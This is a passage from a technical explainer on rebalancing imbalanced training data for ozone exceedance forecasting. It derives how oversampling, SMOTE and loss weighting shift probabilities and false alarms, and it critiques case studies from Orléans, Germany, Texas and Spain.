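2. Pick out the n exceedances in the training set.
3. Train a forest on these exceedances alone.
4. Draw weather inputs at random from the exceedances and let this forest predict the ozone, until there are K × n artificial cases.
5. Add N − K × n randomly chosen ordinary days, which brings the total back to N.
6. Train a new forest on the combined set.
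7. Compare it with a forest trained on the original data.

In the 1,000-day example, K = 5 gives 100 artificial exceedances and 900 ordinary days. K therefore differs slightly from the rebalancing factor k, which is 5.4 here. Deng and colleagues tried values of K from 2 to 10 and chose the one that performed best. In south-western Germany, where 7.7% of days were exceedances, K = 10 would make 77% of the training set artificial.

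A forest trained only on values above 120 can only predict values above 120, so every artificial case is an exceedance. If step 4 draws the inputs for a whole day together, all the weather comes from real exceedances and only the ozone values are new. Those values are predictions, which tend to vary less than measurements, so the method is close to repeating the exceedances with smoothed ozone values. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the final training set contains none of the original exceedances, so it may lack the highest measured values.

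### Why repetition and loss weighting are equivalent

Back-propagation calculates the gradient of the loss, which sets the direction and size of each adjustment to the network's weights. Let g be the gradient for a single day. With 49 copies of each exceedance, a case drawn at random from the 1,960 has the expected gradient

(1/1,960) × [sum of g over ordinary days + 49 × sum of g over exceedances]

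With loss weighting, the computer draws one of the original 1,000 days and multiplies g by 49 if it is an exceedance. The expected gradient is

(1/1,000) × [sum of g over ordinary days + 49 × sum of g over exceedances]

The brackets are identical, as they would be for any other k. The factor in front affects only the size of each step, which the forecaster can correct by adjusting the learning rate, which controls step size. Li and colleagues prove the equivalence for training that uses all the data at every step. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) shows that the expected gradients also agree when each step uses a random sample.

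Undersampling also gives the same gradient direction as loss weighting, but only on average over all possible selections of ordinary days. If a forecaster selects 20 ordinary days once and trains on that selection, the direction depends on which days were selected. SMOTE is not equivalent to loss weighting even on average, because it creates new inputs that have their own gradients.

### Noise and step size

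Although the expected gradients agree, individual steps can differ greatly. Suppose that at some point in training, each exceedance pushes one of the network's weights up by 1 unit and each ordinary day pushes it down by 1. With balanced sampling, half the draws push up and half push down, so the average is 0 and the variance is 1. With loss weights scaled to an average of 1, each exceedance pushes up by 25 and each ordinary day pushes down by 0.51. The average is still 0, but the variance is

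0.02 × 25² + 0.98 × 0.51² ≈ 12.8

Loss weighting would therefore need batches about 13 times as large for equally steady steps. *Constant Step Size Least-Mean-Square* (2014) cites the same concern about huge gradients from rare cases as a reason to sample them more often instead of weighting them. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) also attributes oversampling's greater stability to its smaller variance.

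An and colleagues analyzed loss weights and balanced sampling in a simple model with one adjustable number and two possible solutions, one slightly better than the other. Applying their formulas to a ratio of 49 to 1 shows that training with loss weights stays near the better solution only if the learning rate is below about 0.08. With balanced sampling, the limit is about 2. In their simulation with a ratio of 9 to 1, training with loss weights started close to the better solution and soon jumped to the worse one, while training with balanced sampling stayed near the better one. Real networks are far more complicated, so these limits are only an illustration.

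Li and colleagues compared weighted sampling with loss weights in translation, using 56 million Czech sentence pairs and 600,000 Romanian ones. Gradient size varied less between batches with sampling (a variance of 0.62) than with loss weights (2.25). The model also learned faster with sampling, but both methods eventually reached the same error on validation data (examples kept out of training to check progress).

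### Memorised cases and discarded days

Oversampling speeds up learning, but it can also cause overfitting when there are few rare cases. A network trained repeatedly on the same 20 exceedances may memorise their peculiarities instead of learning what they have in common. In one of the translation experiments, strong oversampling led the model to overfit Romanian before it had finished learning French.

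The usual defence is early stopping, ending training when the error on the validation data starts to rise. This is difficult with 20 exceedances, because if the forecaster sets aside four of them for validation, one unusual day can change the stopping point.

Li and colleagues instead oversampled heavily in the first half of training and returned to natural proportions in the second. This worked well for translation, where the system is always given the target language. An ozone network has no such information about whether tomorrow will be an exceedance, so returning to natural proportions would push its forecast probabilities back towards their original level. That would undo much of the rebalancing, although the network might keep anything useful it had learned about exceedances.

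Stopping training late can also cancel the effect of loss weights. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, with loss weights that favoured one animal by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network classified as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. A network that can classify every training picture correctly does not have to trade errors on cats against errors on dogs, so the loss weights have little influence. A penalty on large network weights (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, and removing pictures of one animal had a lasting effect.

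The same theory suggests that exact copies would also lose their influence, because the location of the training cases matters in the end, not their number. This is more of a concern for a large network trained for a long time on a short record than for a tiny network like the one in Orléans, which cannot fit every day perfectly. Noisy outcomes do not prevent the loss, since the weights' effect faded even after Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training pictures.

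Byrd and Lipton suggest undersampling as an alternative for sufficiently large training sets, but the loss of data is severe for small ones. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) compares undersampling with loss weighting when only the last layer of a network is retrained. Undersampling led to much higher error on both the rare and the common class when the layer had many weights per case, but the two methods performed equally well when it had very few. In the 1,000-day example, undersampling from 1,000 days to 40 gives the network 25 times as many weights per case.

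### Special problems with weather records

Many networks use a sequence of past values as input, which makes the clustering of events a bigger problem. If a network uses the previous 72 hours to make a new forecast every hour, two consecutive cases share 71 of those hours. Repeating each hour of a 20-hour episode 49 times therefore produces 980 very similar cases. Sampling by episode, so that each has the same total influence, would prevent one long heatwave from dominating training.

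It is safer to cut the record into 72-hour windows and then choose among them than to delete ordinary hours first. Deleting hours first leaves hidden gaps inside the windows, so Tuesday morning may directly follow Sunday night. Loss weighting avoids this problem because it leaves the record intact.

Rebalancing must also come after the data are split into training and test sets. Otherwise, copies of a test day, or artificial days made from it, can end up in the training set. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of applications of SMOTE make this mistake. Brown-Steiner and colleagues split their data first but then applied SMOTE to the test set too. They therefore tested their model on partly artificial data in which about half the cases were high-ozone days.

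Doing the steps in the correct order does not help if days are assigned to the training and test sets at random. The second day of a heatwave may then be in the training set and the third in the test set, and rebalancing gives the training day extra influence. Brown-Steiner and colleagues assigned 70% of their data to training at random, and their inputs included the previous day's ozone. Deng and colleagues compared random splits with splits by year for their forest without augmentation. With splits by year, the forest predicted a smaller share of exceedances in all four regions, by 2 to 18 percentage points. Around Berlin the share fell from 63% to 45%. They suggest that the forest lacked information on emissions, which change from year to year, but similarity between neighbouring days in the random splits could also explain the drop. They tested the augmented forest only with random splits.

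Interpolating between two real weather states can also produce an impossible one. Averaging wind directions of 350° and 10°, both roughly north, gives 180°, which is south. Splitting the wind into east–west and north–south components solves this, but other relationships are harder to preserve. For example, the air might be saturated on two foggy mornings, one at 5 °C and one at 15 °C. Averaging their temperatures and water vapour pressures gives air at 10 °C with a relative humidity of about 105%, which is not realistic near the ground.

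Interpolating between sequences can also blur the timing of events. If the wind changes abruptly at 9:00 on one day and at 15:00 on another, a day interpolated halfway between them has two half-sized changes, one at each time. A network trained on such days may learn a pattern that will never occur in real use. Repetition, weighted sampling and loss weighting avoid this problem because they use only weather that really happened.

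## Why does rebalancing produce more false alarms?

In an ideal network, rebalancing by a factor k multiplies the odds in every forecast by k. If the warning threshold stays the same, the network also warns on days with a lower true risk, and most of those days have no exceedance.

### What rebalancing does to a probability

The earlier rise from 9% to about 50% with k = 10 is one case of a general rule. A network has to give all days with the same inputs the same probability, and the best fit is the share of exceedances among them in training. If their true probability is p, the exceedances contribute kp and the other days 1 − p, so the network learns

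p' = kp ÷ (kp + 1 − p)

This is the same as multiplying the odds by k:

p'/(1 − p') = k × p/(1 − p)

Bayes' rule shows why the same k applies in all weather. The odds of an exceedance, given the inputs, are the base-rate odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common these inputs are on exceedance days than on other days. If 2% of days are exceedances, the base-rate odds are 1 to 49. Full balancing raises them to 1 to 1 but doesn't change the likelihood ratio. For a day with a 9% risk, that ratio is about 4.8, so the odds after balancing are about 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83%.

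A forecaster who knows k can recover the true probability with the inverse formula:

p = p' ÷ (p' + k(1 − p'))

With k = 49, an output of 83% converts back to 9%.

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) tested a correction of this kind on a small neural network. They trained it on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then applied it to test sets in which one class made up only 10% of cases. The network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without the correction and 94.0% with it. When they estimated the base rate from the unlabelled test cases instead of using the true one, they got 14.7% rather than 10%, but the correction still raised accuracy to 93.6%.

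The formula predates its use with neural networks. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, trace it to work from the 1970s, including an unpublished comment by the economist Daniel McFadden. Their data had 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. They wanted to save researchers effort by letting them collect all the wars and only a small sample of the peaceful pairs. Keeping equal numbers of war and peace records would make k about 291.

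King and Zeng correct for this by subtracting ln k from the constant term of a logistic regression, which is the simplest probability network, with no layers between input and output. The reverse adjustment works for larger networks. The number that enters the final sigmoid is the logarithm of the odds, so adding ln 49 (about 3.9) to it in an ordinary network gives the same forecasts as ideal training with k = 49.

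### What happens to the warning threshold

The rebalanced output passes 0.5 when kp is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1/(1 + k)

With k = 49, the network therefore warns whenever the true risk exceeds 2%, which is also the base rate. Full balancing always makes 1/(1 + k) equal to the base rate, so a fully balanced network with a threshold of 0.5 warns on every day that is riskier than average.

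The cost in false alarms can be worked out for the earlier example in which daily peak ozone has a mean of 110 µg/m³ and a standard deviation of 30, and each forecast leaves an uncertainty of 15. About 98 days in 10,000 exceed 180. An ideal probability network with a warning threshold of 0.5 would perform as follows:

| k | Warns when true risk exceeds | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate | False alarm ratio |
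|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24 | 11 | 24% | 31% |
| 10 | 9% | 74 | 198 | 75% | 73% |
| 49 | 2% | 91 | 566 | 93% | 86% |
| 101 (full balancing) | 1% | 94 | 796 | 96% | 89% |

Raising k from 1 to 10 adds 50 hits and 187 false alarms. Raising it from 10 to 49 adds 17 hits and 368 false alarms, and the last step adds 3 hits and 230 false alarms.

False alarms are bound to outnumber hits among the added warnings. A day that gets a warning only because of rebalancing must have a true risk below 50%, since the network would otherwise have warned anyway. Days that barely qualify for a warning have a risk of 1/(1 + k), or k false alarms for every hit. Using a threshold of 0.5 after rebalancing therefore treats a miss as k times as harmful as a false alarm, whether or not the forecaster intended that.

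An ordinary network with its warning threshold lowered to 1/(1 + k) would issue the same warnings as the rebalanced one. The formula doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so the ROC curve stays the same, and rebalancing only moves the forecaster to a different point on it.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, worked back from the desired threshold to the training set. Multiplying the number of ordinary cases by t/(1 − t) makes a standard classifier warn at a true risk of t. For warnings at a 10% risk, the factor is 1/9, so a forecaster with 980 ordinary days would keep 109. Elkan wrote that no one had published the general rule before, although rebalancing was already common.

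Later work applied the same reasoning to particular methods. *When is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) derived the formula for undersampling, using the share of ordinary cases kept (1/k) instead of k. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) covered random undersampling and oversampling in medical risk models. In its simulations and in data from a stroke trial, converting the probabilities back generally improved calibration and left the area under the ROC curve the same.

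### The same effect on forecasts of concentration

Rebalancing changes the average learned by a network that forecasts concentrations. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that if f(y) describes how likely each concentration y is on a given day, and training multiplies the squared error by a weight w(y), then the best forecast is the mean of the distribution proportional to w(y)f(y).

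When exceedances have a weight of k and other days a weight of 1, that mean is

forecast = p' × M₁ + (1 − p') × M₀

Here M₁ is the average ozone if the day is an exceedance, M₀ is the average if it is not, and p' is the inflated probability from before. On the day centred on 160 µg/m³, where M₁ is 187 and M₀ is 157, the formula gives the earlier forecast of 172 for k = 10. With k = 49, p' is 83% and the forecast is 182, which triggers a warning. The true risk is still 9%, so about nine in ten such warnings will be false.

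Gneiting argues more broadly that a single-number forecast is hard to interpret or judge unless everyone knows which feature of the distribution it represents. For example, the expected ozone is still 160, so a user who reads the 182 as the expected value will overestimate it by 22.

Rebalancing affects this kind of network less, so the same k also produces fewer false alarms. In the 10,000-day example with k = 49, a concentration network would warn when the true risk exceeded about 7%, compared with 2% for the probability network. It would score 78 hits and 250 false alarms, while the probability network would score 91 hits and 566 false alarms.

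Balancing the whole range of concentrations works the same way. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that it divides the likelihood of each concentration by how common that concentration is in the training data, then rescales the result. In the ozone example, this moves every forecast a third further from the overall mean of 110, so the forecast for the day centred on 160 rises to about 177 and a clean day's forecast of 80 falls to 70. The network then warns when the true risk exceeds about 12%.

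Ren and colleagues say that ordinary squared error makes a network underestimate rare values. This is consistent with squared error leading to the correct average, because the underestimate appears when days are grouped by the ozone that occurred, and the correct average appears when they are grouped by the forecast. In this example, on days when ozone reaches 190, the ordinary forecasts average only 170, while the balanced forecasts average 190. But on days when the balanced forecast is 190, ozone averages only 170, whereas ozone matches the ordinary forecast on average. A forecaster has to decide on a warning before the outcome is known, so the ordinary forecast is the accurate guide to the risk.

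Ren and colleagues' own method, Balanced MSE, aims for balanced forecasts without weighting the errors. During training, it converts the network's balanced forecast back to natural proportions before comparing it with the data. It skips this conversion when the trained network is used to make forecasts. In a test with artificial data scattered around a straight line, weighting the errors gave worse results as the data became more uneven, while Balanced MSE stayed close to the true line. But Ren and colleagues judge success on test sets in which all values are equally common, and values in real ozone records are far from equally common. A better way of producing balanced forecasts would not remove the false alarms that come with them.

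### When the formulas are exact

The formulas hold exactly if the selection or weighting of days depends only on the outcome, the training data are plentiful, and the model is flexible enough to represent the true risk. In practice, at least one of these conditions often fails.

Selection can depend on the inputs by accident. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients have sought medical care as well as having cancer, so a model's estimates would mix the effects of the two. An ozone forecaster could make a similar mistake by discarding nine in ten ordinary winter days, because they seem uninformative, and keeping all the ordinary summer days. The forecast odds would rise tenfold in winter and stay the same in summer. If the ordinary days were evenly split between the seasons, k would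 be 1.8 overall, and correcting every forecast by that factor would give the wrong odds in both seasons.

SMOTE violates the same condition because it changes the mix of weather among the exceedances. Its artificial days lie between real ones, so they are concentrated in typical ozone weather and scarce at the edges of the range. The effective k therefore varies from day to day. If SMOTE doubled the share of exceedances with one kind of weather and halved the share with another, a nominal k of 10 would act as 20 for the first kind and 5 for the second.

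*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested whether the inverse formula could repair forecasts after SMOTE, using models built from many decision trees on five non-weather datasets. For one type of model, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.090 after SMOTE and 0.096 after the correction, so the formula did not help. Adjusting the probabilities to match outcomes in data kept out of training reduced the gap to 0.026.

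Liu suggests that the correction failed because SMOTE changes the distribution of the inputs. But SMOTE had widened the gap only slightly to begin with, from 0.082 to 0.089, so there was little inflation for the formula to remove. The results for a dataset of 8,000 cases, in which 24% were events, point to another problem. Four methods all balanced the data fully, with k at about 3.2, and the formula would give the same forecasts for each:

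| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.022 |
| SMOTE | 0.024 |
| Weighting | 0.039 |
| Repetition | 0.050 |
| Undersampling | 0.123 |

Repetition and weighting depend only on the outcome, yet they changed the probabilities much less than undersampling did. This is probably because these models fitted their training cases so closely that extra copies or weights made little difference, much as loss weights lost their effect in Byrd and Lipton's long training runs. A forecaster who applied the inverse formula to such a model's probabilities would make them too low. The ideal model has to be flexible enough to follow the true risk without memorising individual outcomes.

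Undersampling also causes a separate kind of error by shrinking the training set. In the 1,000-day example, full undersampling leaves only 40 days, and Dal Pozzolo and colleagues stress that losing data this way makes the estimated probabilities more variable. The formula still describes what the network would learn on average from unlimited data, but a network trained on one set of 40 days may give very different probabilities.

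On a dataset with 70 ordinary cases per event, Liu found that undersampling to about 50 cases raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set, because a balanced random sample of the same size gave almost the same gap (0.397). But that sample was also half events, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone could explain a gap that large, because a model with no skill, trained on half events, would forecast 50% for every case when the true rate was 1.4%, a gap of 0.49.

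Training on natural proportions has a small-sample problem as well, and it works in the opposite direction. King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. For a simple case with n records and an average event probability of π, the error in the logarithm of the odds is roughly

(π − 0.5) ÷ [nπ(1 − π)]

For 1,000 days and a 2% base rate, this makes the odds about 2% too low. For the 5 exceedances in 613 days at Orléans, it makes them about 9% too low. These errors are small compared with the random uncertainty from so few events, and tiny compared with multiplying the odds by 49. The bias also shrinks as more data are collected, even if events stay equally rare. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) also attributes the problem to a low count of events, not a low proportion.

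If a model is too simple, rebalancing changes more than its constant term. Suppose the risk of an exceedance rises slowly with temperature up to 30 °C and steeply above it, but the model can fit only one slope. Trained on natural proportions, it will mostly fit the many cooler days. Giving exceedances more weight increases the influence of hot days on the fit, so the slope changes too, and subtracting ln k no longer restores the original forecasts. If the model has several inputs, the ranking of days can also change, and it may get better or worse.

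## What happened when ozone forecasters were rebalanced?

Studies in Orléans and Germany found that both hits and false alarms rose when ozone models were rebalanced. In Germany, there were between 0.5 and 0.75 extra false alarms for each extra hit. In Orléans, there were roughly ten, but that figure depends on a single day. Other studies report only average errors, hit rates or summary scores, so their gains are harder to judge.

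An early study, from 2000, forecast daily peak ozone at 10 monitoring stations in the Lower Fraser Valley of British Columbia. Groups of neural networks, trained on records from 1991 to 1996, explained on average 7% more of the variance than linear regression with the same inputs, but every model did poorly on days above Canada's objective of 82 parts per billion (about 160 µg/m³). Histogram equalisation, which repeats days until each range of concentrations is equally common, made the forecasts for those days more accurate. Raising the forecasts for all days can also improve accuracy on high-ozone days, so the gain means little without the number of false alarms.

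### Extra false alarms per extra hit

When a change to a model adds both hits and false alarms, dividing one increase by the other gives the price of the change:

extra false alarms per extra hit = (false alarms after − false alarms before) ÷ (hits after − hits before)

If rebalancing adds four false alarms for each extra detection, one in five of the added warnings is right, and the change is worthwhile if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. The false alarm ratio is less useful for this decision because it covers all warnings. If a model already gives many correct warnings, the ratio can stay low even when too many of the added ones are false.

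For comparison, raising k from 1 to 10 in the earlier 10,000-day example gave the ideal probability network 3.7 extra false alarms per extra hit, and raising it from 10 to 49 gave about 22. The ratio can't fall below 1 for that network because its added warnings always include more false alarms than hits.

### Seven exceedances in Orléans

Dutot and colleagues tested a plain network, two networks with thinned training sets, a neural classifier (the probability network described earlier) and a logistic regression. The test period was again the summer of 2003, which had 7 exceedances in 105 days. They report false alarm rates and success indexes (the hit rate minus the false alarm rate) but not hit rates, which can be recovered by adding the two. The plain network's hit rate is 0.65 + 0.06 = 0.71, or 5 of the 7 exceedances.

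| Model | k | Hits (of 7) | False alarm rate | Success index | Average error (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1 | 5 | 6% | 0.65 | +5 |
| Rebalanced, 100 training days | 6 | 6 | 14% | 0.72 | +7 |
| Rebalanced, 50 training days | 13 | 6 | 17% | 0.69 | +11 |
| Neural classifier | 1 | 6 | 8% | 0.78 | – |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 7 | 34% | 0.66 | – |

The first three rows match the theory. Stronger rebalancing pushed the forecasts further above the measurements on average and raised the false alarm rate. Over 98 ordinary days, the rates correspond to about 6, 14 and 17 false alarms. The one extra hit came with about 8 more false alarms under the milder rebalancing and 11 more under the stronger.

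The rebalanced networks caught 6 of the 7 events and the plain network caught 5, but a difference of one hit is very little evidence that rebalancing improved detection. With 6 hits, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate runs from 42% to almost 100%, and the interval for 5 hits covers most of the same range. If the rebalanced networks had missed one more event, they would have had no more hits than the plain network and still many more false alarms.

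The paper's text is also inconsistent with its table. The text reports only 4 hits for the network with 100 training days, but 4 hits and a false alarm rate of 14% would give a success index of 0.43, not the 0.72 in the table. The only model in the table whose scores imply 4 hits is CHIMERE, a physical and chemical model that Dutot and colleagues included for comparison, so the 4 hits in the text may be CHIMERE's. The false alarm counts are slightly inconsistent too. The text gives 12 for the network with 100 training days and 29 for the logistic regression, while the rates imply about 14 and 33.

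The team also thinned the test set for the network with 50 training days, from 105 days to 70. Random thinning should not change the false alarm rate much, but it reduces the number of false alarms. That network would have raised about 11 false alarms on the 63 ordinary days in its test set, compared with 17 on the full 98. Its false alarm ratio would therefore look better, at 65% instead of 74%.

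The team added a margin for uncertainty to each concentration forecast before comparing it with 180, and the formula makes this margin wider when there are fewer training days. Other things being equal, cutting the training set from 613 days to 50 would widen the margin by a factor of about 3.5 (the square root of 613/50). Some of the extra warnings may therefore come from the smaller training set rather than from its higher share of exceedances.

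The neural classifier matched the rebalanced networks on hits and gave about half as many false alarms, although it trained on all 613 days. But the printed formula for its training labels marks a day as an exceedance when the first network's estimate plus the margin reaches 180, not when the measured ozone does. If this isn't a misprint, the classifier may have learned from more than the five real exceedances, which would also be a kind of rebalancing. At Orléans's other two stations, it caught 6 of 6 exceedances with 10 false alarms at one and 6 of 8 with 4 at the other. Across all three stations, it had 18 hits, 3 misses and 20 false alarms, but the stations shared the same summer weather, so these totals are weaker evidence than they appear.

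Without any rebalancing, the logistic regression caught every exceedance and had by far the most false alarms. Its only inputs were ozone at noon the day before, wind speed and the frequency of south-westerly wind. According to the printed equation, its probability passes 0.5 on a calm day whenever the previous noon's ozone exceeded about 134 µg/m³, whatever the temperature. Noon values that high were probably much more common in the hot summer of 2003 than in the training years.

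Dutot and colleagues also scored a simple forecast that tomorrow's ozone will equal today's. It caught 5 exceedances with a false alarm rate of 7%, almost the same as the plain network, so the plain network was a weak baseline for the rebalanced networks to improve on.

### A cheaper trade in Germany

Deng and colleagues had far more events to work with in Germany. They compared four remedies at 11 stations in the north-east, most of them around Berlin. Ozone exceeded the limit, a daily eight-hour maximum of 120 µg/m³, in 986 of the 16,071 test cases (6.1%). All the models were random forests, so the results may not carry over to neural networks.

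The four remedies were the team's own augmentation method, SMOTE, a weighted loss and a lowered limit. The augmentation method replaces the real exceedances in training with a larger number of artificial ones. With the lowered limit, the forest trains on ordinary data and a forecast somewhat below 120 counts as a warning. Deng and colleagues took this idea from Vicente and colleagues, who tested it in Catalonia in 2024 along with a lower classification threshold. They found that the two gave similar results and reported only the lowered limit.

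| Method | Hits | Misses | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Extra false alarms per extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain forest | 574 | 412 | 84 | 13% | – |
| Augmentation | 790 | 196 | 201 | 20% | 0.54 |
| SMOTE | 753 | 233 | 192 | 20% | 0.60 |
| Weighted loss | 638 | 348 | 124 | 16% | 0.63 |
| Lowered limit | 747 | 239 | 215 | 22% | 0.76 |

With augmentation, the hit rate rose from 58% to 80% and the false alarm rate from 0.6% to 1.3%. Of the 333 added warnings, 216 were correct. Each of the four remedies also reduced the total number of wrong forecasts, from 496 to between 397 and 472, so all four did better than the plain forest even if a miss counts as no worse than a false alarm.

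The plain forest's forecasts were too low near the limit, since extra detections came with fewer than one added false alarm each. If its forecasts had matched the average ozone on such days, with errors equally likely in both directions, fewer than half of the days forecast at just under 120 would have been exceedances. But when the team lowered the threshold for warnings, 173 of the 304 added warnings were right, or 57%. A forest forecasts by averaging similar training days, and near the top of the range most of those days have lower ozone, which pulls the forecast down. Rebalancing corrected this error as well as shifting the balance between misses and false alarms.

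The average errors also suggest that the plain forest could have been more accurate. Augmentation reduced the typical error in two of the four German regions, from 15.2 to 14.2 µg/m³ in the south-east and from 11.5 to 11.3 around Berlin, and raised it slightly in the other two. If the plain forest had minimized squared error on ordinary data, a rebalanced one could have beaten it on that measure only by chance.

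Augmentation raised the hit rate in all four regions:

| Region | Share of days above 120 µg/m³ | Hit rate, plain forest | Hit rate, augmented forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| South-east | 4.7% | 53% | 78% |
| South-west | 7.7% | 54% | 69% |
| North-east (Berlin) | 5.2% | 63% | 76% |
| North-west (Bremen) | 3.5% | 65% | 73% |

Deng and colleagues report false alarms only for the north-east, so the effect on false alarms in the south-east, where the gain was largest, is unknown. They also tested a plain neural network without rebalancing its training data, and it caught between 39% and 53% of exceedances, depending on the region.

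### Doubts about the German figures

The forests were given the measured temperature, sunshine, humidity and wind of the day in question, which a real forecaster would not have. They therefore reconstructed ozone from known weather instead of forecasting it. Dutot and colleagues used weather predictions issued the day before. Errors in predicted weather make dangerous days harder to tell from safe ones, so each extra hit would probably come with more false alarms.

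The way the team split the data matters even more. Besides the random and year-by-year splits already described, it tried leaving out whole stations. Near Berlin, the plain forest caught these shares of exceedances:

| Data kept out of training | Hit rate |
|---|---|
| Random cases | 63% |
| Whole stations | 65% |
| Whole years | 45% |

Leaving out a station did no harm, probably because the training set still contained the same days at neighbouring stations. During a Berlin heatwave, ozone at one station is a good guide to ozone at the next. Leaving out whole years removes the neighbouring stations' data for those days too, and the drop is larger than the 13 points that augmentation added in the same region. A forecaster always works on a year the model has not seen, so 45% is the more realistic starting point. Augmentation might still help on unseen years, but it was tested only with random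 splits, where some of the artificial exceedances come from the same heatwaves as the test cases.

Deng and colleagues say they used random splits to assess augmentation. A random fifth of the north-eastern record would contain about 833 exceedances, but the method comparison has 986, a difference too large to be due to chance. A second set of results for the same region, labelled 2015 to 2018, has 855. In that set, augmentation raised hits from 526 to 656 and false alarms from 114 to 161, which is only 0.36 extra false alarms per extra hit. The effect has the same direction in both sets, but Deng and colleagues don't explain why the sets differ.

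The table also shows each remedy at only one setting. Augmentation had 43 more hits and 14 fewer false alarms than the lowered limit. The weighted loss had the fewest hits and the fewest false alarms, but that may be because it was applied less strongly. The team doesn't say which performance measure it used to choose the amount of augmentation.

### Average errors in Texas

Brown-Steiner and colleagues studied El Paso and the Houston area from 2005 to 2019, using additive regression models with and without SMOTE. They counted the top tenth of days as high-ozone days and reported typical errors (root mean square errors) in parts per billion:

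| Area | Model | All days | High-ozone days |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso | Plain | 6.95 | 10.76 |
| El Paso | SMOTE | 8.17 | 7.52 |
| Houston | Plain | 8.93 | 11.82 |
| Houston | SMOTE | 10.37 | 10.08 |

SMOTE improved the forecasts on high-ozone days but made them worse overall. High-ozone days make up a tenth of the total, so the El Paso figures imply that the typical error on the other days rose from about 6.4 with the plain model to at least 8.2 with SMOTE. In Houston, it rose from about 8.6 to at least 10.4.

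These are minimum figures because Brown-Steiner and colleagues resampled the test data too. About half the cases in the resampled test set were high-ozone days. If the overall error with SMOTE was calculated on that set, the error on ordinary days in El Paso must have been about 8.8. The two models' overall errors would then be calculated on different mixtures of days and could not be compared directly.

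The results for single stations are more favourable to SMOTE. It reduced the error on high-ozone days at all 12 stations and the overall error at 8 of them. The reduction in overall error is surprising because the plain model is trained to minimise that error. The change in the test data may explain it.

These results don't show how many warnings would have been right. A model can reduce its error on a day at 75 parts per billion by raising the forecast from 60 to 68, which still gives no warning at a limit of 70. It can also raise many ordinary forecasts from 60 to 68 without causing any false alarms. Brown-Steiner and colleagues define the hit rate, but their main results include neither hit rates nor false alarms. They note that both models failed to predict the very highest values. As in Germany, the weather inputs were same-day measurements.

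### Lower warning thresholds in Houston

Another study of Houston shows how false alarms rise with hits when a forecaster lowers the warning threshold without changing the training data. In *Forecasting Skewed Biased Stochastic Ozone Days*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues used about 2,500 days of data from 1998 to 2004, with 72 measurements for each day. Their models were groups of decision trees that output probabilities. Ozone exceeded an eight-hour limit of 80 parts per billion on about 5% of days and a one-hour limit of 120 on about 2%.

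The test was stricter than the German one. For each year from 1999 to 2004, the team trained the models on earlier years only. It also used the earlier years to find two warning thresholds, one that would catch 40% of ozone days and one that would catch 60%. The published hit rates and precisions, averaged over the six years, give these approximate numbers for every 100 ozone days:

| Limit | Type of trees | Hits and false alarms, higher threshold | Hits and false alarms, lower threshold | Extra false alarms per extra hit |
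|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour | Bagged | 31 and 42 | 55 and 104 | 2.5 |
| Eight-hour | Random | 38 and 71 | 61 and 127 | 2.5 |
| One-hour | Bagged | 38 and 156 | 69 and 377 | 7 |
| One-hour | Random | 39 and 186 | 55 and 396 | 14 |

Bagged trees each learn from a different random sample of the days, while random trees choose at random which measurement to use at each branch. For both types, each extra hit brought several times as many extra false alarms for the rarer event. Days over the eight-hour limit had nearly the same base rate as events in the German test set, but each extra hit brought more than three times as many extra false alarms as with any of the German remedies. Houston's ozone may be harder to predict, and the stricter test probably accounts for some of the gap.

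In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept only the months that had at least one ozone day. This left 46 of the 84 months for the eight-hour limit and roughly doubled the odds of an ozone day, so it amounts to mild undersampling by season. The bagged trees then caught 65% of ozone days at one threshold and 73% at a lower one. Lowering the threshold added about 9 false alarms for each extra ozone day caught. The team also removed the quiet months from the test years, so the test left out any false alarms in those months. Forecasters cannot do this in practice because they don't know in advance which months will have no ozone days.

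A better model can catch more ozone days with fewer false alarms. The state environmental agency's formula, based on temperature, sunlight, wind and background ozone, caught 57 of every 100 eight-hour ozone days with about 193 false alarms. The random trees at their lower threshold caught 61 with about 127 false alarms.

### Partial results from other places

*Forecasting ozone threshold exceedances in urban background areas using supervised classification* (Gómez Losada, 2018) compared nine kinds of classifier on hourly records from five sites. A neural network and a decision-tree program called C5.0 performed best. Earlier results from the same project, for five stations in Andalusia, Spain, show how much the choice of score matters. Exceedances made up 0.8% to 3.2% of cases, and the training sets contained only a random selection of the ordinary ones. The area under the ROC curve looked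 good, at 0.78 to 0.95, but the Matthews correlation coefficient was only 0.14 to 0.42. This coefficient measures how closely warnings match events, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

Those low coefficients imply many false alarms. If a classifier caught 80% of the exceedances at these base rates, about a quarter of its warnings would be right with a coefficient of 0.42, and only 3% to 6% with a coefficient of 0.14. A third score, the area under the curve of precision against hit rate, was between 0.78 and 0.94. Values that high are hard to reconcile with the low coefficients unless the score was calculated on balanced data or the warning thresholds were badly chosen.

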